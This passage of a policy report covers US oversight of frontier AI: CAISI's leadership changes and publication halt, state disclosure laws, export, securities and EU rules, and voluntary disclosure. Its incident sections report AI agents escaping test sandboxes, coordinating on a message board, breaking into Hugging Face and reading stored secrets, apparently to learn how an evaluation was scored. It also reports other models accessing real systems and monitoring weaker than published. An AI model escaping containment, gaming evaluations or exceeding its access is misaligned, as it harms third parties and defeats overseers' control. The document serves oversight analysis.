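In April 2026 Commerce chose Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had most recently worked at Anthropic, to lead CAISI. The White House removed Burns four days later. Transformer reports that people attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, which was then fighting the Pentagon over military use of its models.

Commerce could have kept Burns out of decisions about Anthropic, which would have addressed the reasonable objection to the appointment, that nobody should judge a recent employer's models. A general rule against hiring from developers would exclude many of the people who know how to test frontier models, including Christiano.

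Commerce then picked Chris Fall. A spokesman quoted in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) said Fall would bring "the scientific leadership needed". Fall lasted three months and confirmed on 20 July that he had resigned. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* counted him as the third testing chief the administration had lost in about a year. It is less clear whether he left freely. In an August letter to Lutnick, Representative Ro Khanna wrote in one place that Fall had resigned and in another that reports indicated the White House had ousted him. The Associated Press and SAN both describe a resignation and do not indicate that anyone forced him out.

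In July Commerce said it might name a permanent director of CAISI within weeks. By 8 November it had not, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was running CAISI as well as the rest of NIST.

### How far the publication halt reached

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409 (relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). In May, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed the part of its website that described the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without saying why.

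The halt was either incomplete or temporary. NIST released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, and UK AISI and CAISI released their joint assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, on 23 July. Both contain detailed results on hacking, the ability that the June order calls for measuring with a classified benchmark. Officials evidently decided that scores on other tests would not reveal that benchmark.

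NIST does not seem to have published an assessment of any particular model since then, although it updated the Kimi K3 page on 12 August. The Associated Press wrote in November that CAISI had "stopped publishing its research", which is too sweeping. CAISI has continued to publish guidance and methods:

- In October it issued voluntary guidance with two other agencies on handling incidents in which AI agents slip their controls, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026).
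- On 28 October the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark for chemistry risks and the first from its partnership with CAISI, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports.
- On 24 November CAISI asked for comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)).

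So outsiders can still read how CAISI thinks models should be tested, but they no longer get the results.

The effect on American models is harder to judge, because even before June CAISI had published little about them except as comparisons for Chinese ones. The GLM-5.2 assessment named the American models beside their scores, but six days later the text on Kimi K3 referred only to "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", without naming them. Those models ran code of their choosing on the target in an average of 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 never did.

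The published findings also no longer cover censorship. The AI Action Plan directed CAISI to examine whether Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". NIST reported on censorship when CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025, but neither the main findings on GLM-5.2 nor the Kimi K3 assessment mentions it. The June instruction may not be the cause, since none of the nine benchmarks in the May report on DeepSeek V4 measured censorship.

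The stated reason for the pause, that agencies were carrying out an order, is less convincing now because they had finished the framework by early August. The administration doesn't appear to have offered a newer reason for the lack of assessments since.

### The letters from Congress

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected first. On 26 June he wrote to the two White House officials with the most direct say over AI testing, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and science adviser Michael Kratsios, and sent Lutnick only a copy. In the letter, which Senator Budd's office (2026) released, he asked them to let CAISI continue its work and to allow publication "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Budd supported the NSA's new role and wanted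 the two agencies to work together, so his complaint was fairly narrow. He was arguing that the need for secrecy about some hacking tests did not justify stopping the centre from publishing its other work.

Khanna, a California Democrat, went further on 13 August in a letter to Lutnick, released by the House Select Committee on the CCP (Chinese Communist Party) Democrats (2026). He called it dangerous for CAISI to have no permanent leader while Chinese models were improving so fast. He asked Lutnick to provide, by 1 September, the specific justification for the departures of Burns and Fall, the deleted web page and the block on assessments, and to say whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda. Lutnick does not appear to have replied in public.

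Khanna somewhat overstated the halt, since his own letter quotes the Kimi K3 assessment that CAISI had published three weeks earlier. His point about censorship was better supported, because the administration had dropped something its own plan asked for.

### A new name, and a move towards the White House

On 29 September Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). The order did not change existing legal definitions. NIST had the new wording on its long-standing AI topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), by the following afternoon. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) at about the same time. The exact day is unclear, but the new name was in use by 12 October.

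The centre's mission did not change when its name did. NIST lists leading "unclassified evaluations" among the centre's tasks. That phrase dates from June 2025, and the current list is almost the same as the one SSTI reproduced then. However, the word "unclassified" now matters more. When Lutnick first used it, no classified benchmark for frontier models was in prospect. Since June 2026, a classified test, on which the NSA director has the main say, has determined which models the government treats as most dangerous. CAISI's mandate to lead unclassified evaluations does not cover that test.

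The more important change in October concerned who supervises CAISI. The administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the centre about six months earlier, which would be around the time the White House removed Burns. On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two former officials, reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This is probably the same change, though neither account confirms that the three have moved.

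A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with Commerce had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions. The events of June partly support this. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before Commerce forced it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities, but Transformer concluded that the evaluations had little influence on the outcome. Testers who work closer to the decision-makers might be harder to ignore. Some people who spoke to the Associated Press also thought the move could bring CAISI more money.

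But much of the trouble in June was inside the White House and the cabinet. Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent's side thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. Moving three officials under one side of that dispute would not settle it.

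The move also puts the testers closer to people with a stake in the results. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Officials could also be pressured to skew findings against a company the administration dislikes. In May, a critic interviewed by Fortune already feared that evaluations would become "another political tool that the administration wants to own and wield".

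No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a CAISI result, but the Fable 5 case shows how hard a change would be to detect. Only Anthropic has told the public that CAISI's researchers thought highly of the model's original safeguards, and it had a clear interest in saying so. If the researchers had disagreed with the company, or if officials had softened the researchers' conclusion, outsiders would have had no report to check.

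Congress could give CAISI some protection by writing its role into law, as the AI Security and Innovation Act would. The president could then no longer abolish it by order, though he could presumably still influence who leads it. The bill also calls for a study of moving CAISI out of NIST. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have discussed putting CAISI in another department, because Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with safety testing.

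### Why this matters more when companies volunteer

Under the reporting duty, the companies did most of the work. BIS needed people who could write good questions and understand the answers, but an overstretched BIS would still have received the reports and could have read them later. If CAISI has no time to test a model, it produces no results. IFP says more broadly that many important questions about AI go unanswered because no government office has the resources to answer them. A developer has little reason to point out a danger that nobody asked about.

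Political control can distort a compulsory system too. BIS belongs to the same department as CAISI, and a president could tell it to ask companies for nothing, as Trump in effect did. But a developer has to answer a legal demand even if it distrusts the officials behind it, whereas one that distrusts CAISI can offer it fewer models, or offer them later. Anthropic, for instance, is fighting the Pentagon in court while sharing unreleased models with CAISI, whose senior staff may answer to the White House that removed Burns. The company has promised the government more access, but no known law obliges it to keep that promise.

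## What else tells the government about frontier training?

Developers decide how much to show CAISI, but they have some legal duties to disclose, most of them under state law. California's duties have applied since January 2026, and those of New York and Illinois start on 1 January 2027. Federal agencies also collect information from developers for other purposes, such as controlling exports and protecting investors. EU law requires developers to notify the European Commission of their largest models.

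### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same number as in Biden's order. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer that spent 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning would therefore pass the threshold. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue (including affiliates) exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They owe four kinds of disclosure:

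| What | When | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework, covering how the company assesses catastrophic risk, protects unreleased weights and manages internal use | Reviewed yearly, with material changes published within 30 days | The public |
| A transparency report on each new model, with summaries of risk assessments | Before or at deployment | The public |
| A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
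| A report of any critical safety incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same office, or an appropriate authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases |

The state attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow its own safety framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish a shorter transparency report, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them.

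None of these deadlines depends on when training starts. A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins a run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, but it doesn't have to tell anyone. Deployment means making the model available to a third party for use, and the act excludes access given mainly for evaluation. Sending a model to CAISI for testing therefore doesn't count as deployment. Sending it to trusted partners under the federal voluntary framework probably does. If so, the developer would have to publish a transparency report before the general release.

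The summaries of internal use are the most useful part of SB 53 for learning about unreleased models, but the act sets no minimum for what an assessment must contain. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn that if a company has to report only when it has done a risk assessment, it has a reason to skip the assessment or do it less rigorously. SB 53 reduces this problem a little, because a large developer must publish its approach to assessing internal use and then follow it. But a summary need not describe how much computing the model took, or how much of the company's research the model now does, unless the company considers that relevant to catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

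Three of the four categories of reportable incidents require actual harm, so a developer wouldn't have to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody got hurt. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, a state official told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the act (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

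An incident report also contains little: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. Developers need not explain how they noticed the problem or how long they took to stop it. They submit the report through a secure portal that members of the public can also use, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

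*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the act's approach as trusting companies to manage their own risks while letting government check their claims. The checking is the weaker part so far. In August, the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying". The public can read the published frameworks and transparency reports but not the confidential summaries. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on incidents, with the details anonymised and combined. The act requires no equivalent report on internal use.

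### How California's reports could reach Washington

California may pass incident reports to the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. It may also pass on reports from employees responsible for managing the risk of such incidents. The act protects these employees when they report directly to a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. In principle, this could protect an employee who warns about a training run that hasn't started.

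The clause on sharing does not mention the summaries of internal use, and another clause restricts them to staff with a specific need to know. California can therefore tell the federal government about a serious accident, but apparently not about a powerful model that a company has been using internally. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict sharing in this way. They argue that assessments of unreleased models are among the most likely sources of information relevant to national security, and that states often lack the expertise to act on it.

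The act also lets California designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for incident reporting are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard instead, and breaking it counts as a violation of California law. A federal agency could therefore write voluntary guidance for reporting incidents to the federal government, and if California designated it, the state could enforce it against developers that had opted in. California doesn't seem to have designated any federal document yet.

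### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely resembles SB 53, especially since Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It uses the same computing and revenue thresholds and requires the same summaries of internal use every three months. Illinois followed in July with SB 315.

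| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for most incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Required every year |
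| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York's 72-hour deadline starts when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe that it has. The new office can share incident reports with other government bodies at its discretion, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Arnold and Llerena note that all three states define a critical safety incident identically, so the shorter deadline only gets the same few incidents reported sooner.

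New York adds a registration requirement. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, renewed every two years. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. That list could help officials spot a foreign investor, but the statement does not identify the models the company is training.

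The office can also write rules that add to the reporting requirements, which might let it require notice of large training runs, though nobody seems to have proposed this. But the act covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A model that stays on servers in Texas and has users only in California would probably fall outside it. Morrison Foerster points out that SB 53 contains no such limit.

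Illinois will require developers to hire independent auditors from 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, calls this a first for an American state AI law. Developers will have to publish redacted versions of the audits, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. This could correct the main weakness in California, where a company describes its own compliance. But the auditors will check whether companies have obeyed the law, and the law doesn't require companies to report what they plan to train.

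The states have mostly required what the biggest developers were already doing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that proposals that matched industry practice passed and heavier ones failed. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. Even if it is, laws that require existing practice reveal less new information than their length suggests.

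### Federal attempts to override the states

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. In 2025 Congress considered a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. That December, Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to restrict some federal funding for states whose laws his administration considers onerous. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override burdensome state AI laws with light national rules.

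An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to win in court. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the Justice Department joined a suit by the developer xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. But the department does not seem to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

Congress is the bigger threat to these laws. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that in June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override certain state laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override state AI laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither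 draft appears to have become law by early December.

If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, the federal government would lose the incident reports that California can now forward. A federal reporting requirement could instead send the summaries of internal use directly to people equipped to understand them.

### Export licences

A company needs a licence from BIS to send advanced AI chips to China and a number of other countries. The application identifies the buyer, the final user, the intended use, and the quantity and value of the chips. Lying in an application is a crime, and a wilful violation of export control law can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

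Export licence applications can give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) early notice of computing capacity abroad. If an American developer plans a data centre in the Persian Gulf, BIS may know how many chips the site will hold long before anyone switches them on. But chips that stay in the United States need no export licence, and American developers do most of their largest training at home.

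Export licensing seldom covers the models themselves. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but BIS announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic did require licences for particular models, but applications would mainly have identified the people who wanted to use them.

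### Securities filings

A company that wants to sell shares to the public must file a registration statement, usually a Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The statement must disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, including the main risks to the business and its large spending commitments. Investors can sue over misleading statements, and wilful falsehoods are a crime. Once listed, the company files quarterly and annual reports.

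In its amended S-1 of 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its own safety policy. It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. This is unusual because most disclosures that officials receive describe existing models. Officials still can't learn from the filing when the next training run will begin or how large it will be.

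Listed companies must also report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, unless the US attorney general finds that disclosure would endanger national security or public safety. The theft of a frontier model's weights would probably be material to a company whose main asset is that model. The SEC could therefore require a report of a theft that falls outside SB 53 because nobody was hurt.

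But investors often don't need the same information as a security agency. A dangerous ability may matter to shareholders only if it could lead to a lawsuit or delay a product. Very large companies can also train a frontier model without the cost standing out. Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company disclose enormous spending on data centres, but a reader can't tell how much is for training and how much is for cloud customers and other services. A developer that sells no shares to the public doesn't have to file these reports.

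### Government contracts

A federal agency can ask for almost any information as a condition of buying a model. According to the Congressional Research Service, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 requires the AI systems that national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Those agencies therefore have reason to ask for a lot of information, since they can hardly judge these qualities without test results. A standard clause in defense contracts also requires companies to report, within 72 hours, cyberattacks on systems that hold certain military information.

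A company that breaks the terms of a government contract can lose the work, and one that knowingly makes a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's loss. But the agency has to decide what information to require before it signs, and a contract for an existing model need not cover the next one. The agency that bought the product may also not share the information with the rest of the government. Some contracts may require more disclosure, but the public rarely sees the detailed terms.

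Federal contracts can also reduce what state officials learn. California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer, so a secrecy clause in a Pentagon contract could keep some information from the state.

### Electricity data

Training uses so much electricity that energy statistics can show where it might be happening. Suppose each of the 100,000 chips in the first section's example draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. The cluster would need 140 megawatts, which is more power than 100,000 average American homes use. It would use about 97 gigawatt-hours over the 29 days it takes to reach 10^26 operations.

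The Energy Information Administration, the Energy Department's statistics agency, can require major energy consumers to answer its surveys and seek fines if they refuse. In early 2024 it began an emergency mandatory survey of cryptocurrency miners, but dropped it after an industry group and a mining company sued. It is unclear whether the agency is now running a mandatory national survey of data centres. Such a survey could locate large computing clusters and show how fast they are growing.

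A survey of data centers' energy use would be a poor way to detect training. The same chips draw similar amounts of power when they answer customers' questions, and a landlord may rent one building to several companies. Annual totals also wouldn't show a 29-day training run separately. A survey that asked operators who used the chips and for what would be more useful, but an energy agency might struggle to justify those questions.

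### What companies publish by choice

When they release a new model, most leading developers publish a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities, test results and safeguards. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish some of this information, which they can do in a system card, but the rest is still voluntary. Some companies also publish risk reports, which can cover models used internally. Anthropic has let METR review some of its risk reports.

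These documents are public, so federal officials can read them. Developers usually publish system cards on or near a model's release day and seldom include the amount of computing used. They can publish risk reports at other times. Arnold and Llerena relay METR's argument that reporting on a regular schedule saves work and avoids the temptation to rush an assessment before a launch.

A company faces no penalty for leaving out information that no law requires it to disclose. SB 53 does forbid misleading public statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This gives readers some protection, but it may also encourage lawyers to cut voluntary statements.

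### The notice to Brussels

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring advance notice of a training run. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American thresholds. The example cluster would reach that number in about three days. The developer must notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once the model passes this threshold or the developer knows that it will. Developers often know this before training starts.

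The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, that would be $300 million, far more than any American penalty for failing to report. However, the duty falls on companies that put models on the European market, so it probably doesn't cover a model that an American developer intends to keep for its own staff.

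Developers of these models must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the value of this duty depends entirely on which incidents count as serious.

None of this goes to the US government automatically. Article 78(5) of the act allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with other countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. Arnold and Llerena want the United States to use this route, but the country does not seem to have signed such an agreement. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protections, so American officials could learn of some models from it.

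### Before training, afterwards or never

Only the European notice is designed to identify a particular model before its training ends, and often before it starts. In the United States, chip licences, electricity data and spending commitments can show that a company is preparing for a large project, but officials would have to guess what it planned to train. In some cases, they might learn this from an employee or a government contract.

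Companies publish transparency reports and system cards when a model is ready for customers. The summaries of internal use can come earlier, but only after the company has a model to use. Incident reports come only if something goes wrong. Securities filings may mention a model at any stage if it matters enough to investors.

New York's ownership statements never identify a training run, and published safety frameworks do so only by accident. Electricity data and export licences provide information about the machines but not about the model trained on them. If a company trains a model in the United States, keeps it for its own staff and has no reportable incident, the most likely legal record of the model is a confidential summary held by California, which apparently can't forward it to the federal government.

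## How much have developers disclosed when they were free not to?

Developers have published a good deal that no law required, mostly about what their finished models can do. They have published much less about how they protect model weights. The public learned of the most serious accident of 2026 because the victim reported it.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, three months before Biden's order, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test models before release, share information about dangers with governments and each other, protect unreleased weights, and report publicly on their models' abilities and limits. The commitments stayed in place after Trump revoked the order.

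Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether the 16 companies could show that they had kept their commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted from the original text, and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed 76% of the time and settled the rest by discussion with colleagues.

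The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%. The companies that train the largest models therefore did better than the rest, but the average hides big differences between promises:

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 100% |
| Share information with other companies | 56% |
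| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% |
| Share information with governments | 12.5% |

Every company reported its models' abilities, which also helps to sell the models. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. The paper gives an average score of 22.9% for this promise, but the individual scores it lists fit an average of 17%. Some of the 11 hardly develop models, and Meta was giving away the weights of its main models at the time, so their zeros are less alarming than they look. Even so, only Anthropic indicated that it had a programme for detecting insider threats.

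The study measures what companies published, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences in detail. But at least one company met each indicator on model weights, so companies could publish something useful without helping thieves.

For information sharing with governments, the researchers looked for sharing of non-public information and gave the point only to OpenAI and Anthropic, because of their testing agreements. They gave no credit for answers to the compulsory survey of January 2024, presumably because no company had published its answers. Google and Microsoft have since signed testing agreements, so by the same standard at least four companies (25%) would now get the point.

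### Models released before their documentation

In 2025 several developers released models before, or without, the expected safety documents. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card (a short form of system card) about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August.

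None of this proves that the companies skipped the tests, and Google said it had done them. But people were already using Gemini and Grok while outsiders had no results to check. OpenAI arguably broke no promise, because the White House commitments of July 2023 covered only models more powerful than the industry's frontier. The problem with that wording is that it lets developers decide which releases are covered.

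California's SB 53 has since closed part of this gap, because a large developer that publishes its transparency report three weeks late could now face a penalty. A developer could still release a model below the law's computing threshold without a report.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The incidents of July 2026 are a harder test of voluntary disclosure because they happened while developers were testing models, not launching them, so there was no system card to write. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models with reduced safeguards. The models escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

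Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) told the public on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, without identifying whose. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged five days later that the agents were its own. CyberScoop later reported on earlier warning signs inside OpenAI. Together with press accounts, these sources give the following sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
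|---|---|---|
| May | Agents communicate on a message board and an internal team responds | OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags a problem, but the run continues | OpenAI |
| 4 July | An internal service fails and OpenAI takes it offline | OpenAI, then the service's vendor |
| About 9 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which stops them | Hugging Face, then the FBI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public |
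| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside groups publish technical reports | The public |

The dates of the break-in come from a timeline in Fortune (2026), based on Hugging Face's account. Smith writes in *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days* that Reuters put the start two days later.

The FBI heard about the break-in early, but apparently not from OpenAI. According to a Reuters report relayed by Paganini (2026), OpenAI realised what had happened long after Hugging Face had contained the attack and somebody had alerted the FBI. Hugging Face presumably alerted the bureau. It is unclear whether it did so before its own announcement on 16 July, and at that point it couldn't have told the FBI whose agents were involved in the attack. OpenAI told Reuters that the story contained "several inaccuracies",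 but didn't identify them. In its own statement, OpenAI said that its security team discovered the unusual activity internally, but gave no date. The two accounts could both be true if the team noticed something odd and took days to connect it with Hugging Face.

In its July statement and updates, OpenAI said it had informed or worked with its safety committee, the vendor, a security firm and two research groups, but it didn't mention notifying any government agency. It may have told officials privately, since it has a testing agreement with CAISI.

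No federal law seems to have required OpenAI to tell anyone about the attack. The federal law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure is aimed at operators that suffer an attack, rather than at a developer whose models carry one out. A California official said the attack fell short of the state's reporting threshold.

OpenAI eventually disclosed a lot, but it chose when. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more detail and that neither company had given the exact date of the attack. The July statement and updates also don't mention the warnings of May and June, which appear in the technical report OpenAI published five weeks after the first announcement. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), that report also disclosed that the agents had broken into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI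 was still investigating in July, which explains some of the delay, but its staff had noticed the message board in May. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), published the same day as the technical reports, listed things OpenAI had still not disclosed.

OpenAI first said that the models were fixated on finding the test's solutions. METR, one of two outside groups OpenAI invited to investigate, concluded in August that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. It also found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated and that about 700 had joined the attack.

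OpenAI said in its update of 28 July that the most capable model involved was an internal research prototype it never intended to release. The federal voluntary framework reportedly favours versions close to release, so it would probably never have covered this model. Outsiders might not have heard of the model if it had stayed inside its test environment.

### OpenAI's pause and the other incidents

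OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, and wrote that its frontier training now runs without live internet access. It is unclear whether OpenAI told any federal agency during the pause. California's law probably didn't require a report, because nobody is known to have suffered harm and nothing public suggests that the model deceived its developer. The 11-day pause suggests that OpenAI took the event seriously, but the law apparently let the company decide whether to disclose it.

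Other developers disclosed incidents after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' hacking tests and on 30 July disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while assembling records for METR, it found a set that the first search had missed, which included a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then ran a wider search of roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. It disclosed the fourth case and these results on 9 September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), and notified everyone affected. Meta also disclosed that a model had hacked real systems during testing.

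No known law required Anthropic to look for these cases, and a company that wanted to hide them would probably not have searched so widely. But the January case took about eight months to reach the public, and Anthropic did not know about it for most of that time. A duty to report incidents would not have helped until someone noticed one. In this case, an outside review did more good than a reporting deadline could have, because preparing for METR's review uncovered the missing records.

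Britain's AI Security Institute, a government tester, was the first to report one further case, on 4 August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that in nine of the institute's 43 test runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as was then its normal practice. Because it ran the tests itself, it had the records and didn't have to wait for the developer to disclose the case. CAISI could be in the same position when it tests American models, although officials had by then told it to pause its public reports.

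### The October guidance

Three months after the July break-in, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions. The last three are to coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly. gHale (2026) noted in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that the document especially concerns models before deployment and those with reduced safeguards, which describes the models in the break-in.

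The guidance covers much more than California's law does. It defines an incident as agents taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An incident can happen during development and need not affect anyone outside the company. The guidance also has a category for near misses. The agents' unapproved communication at OpenAI in May would arguably count as an incident or a near miss.

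However, a company can ignore all ten practices without penalty. It is also supposed to set its own criteria for incident severity, while a common scoring system is listed as future work. Two developers could therefore have the same accident and disagree about whether it was serious enough to report.

NIST had been working on this before July. At a workshop on 14 May attended by more than 400 people, NIST's slides *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguished a continuing exchange of safety knowledge from a formal report to a designated government body. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report, which still lists sharing incident information as an area for future work.

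### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR has the best evidence of what developers withhold, because some have let it compare their private information with what they publish. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from agents that developers use internally. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies withheld nothing from the published version that was important to METR's conclusions.

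Its later reviews of Anthropic went further. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from an internal version of a report that Anthropic had published in August. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause one, but they thought its report was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

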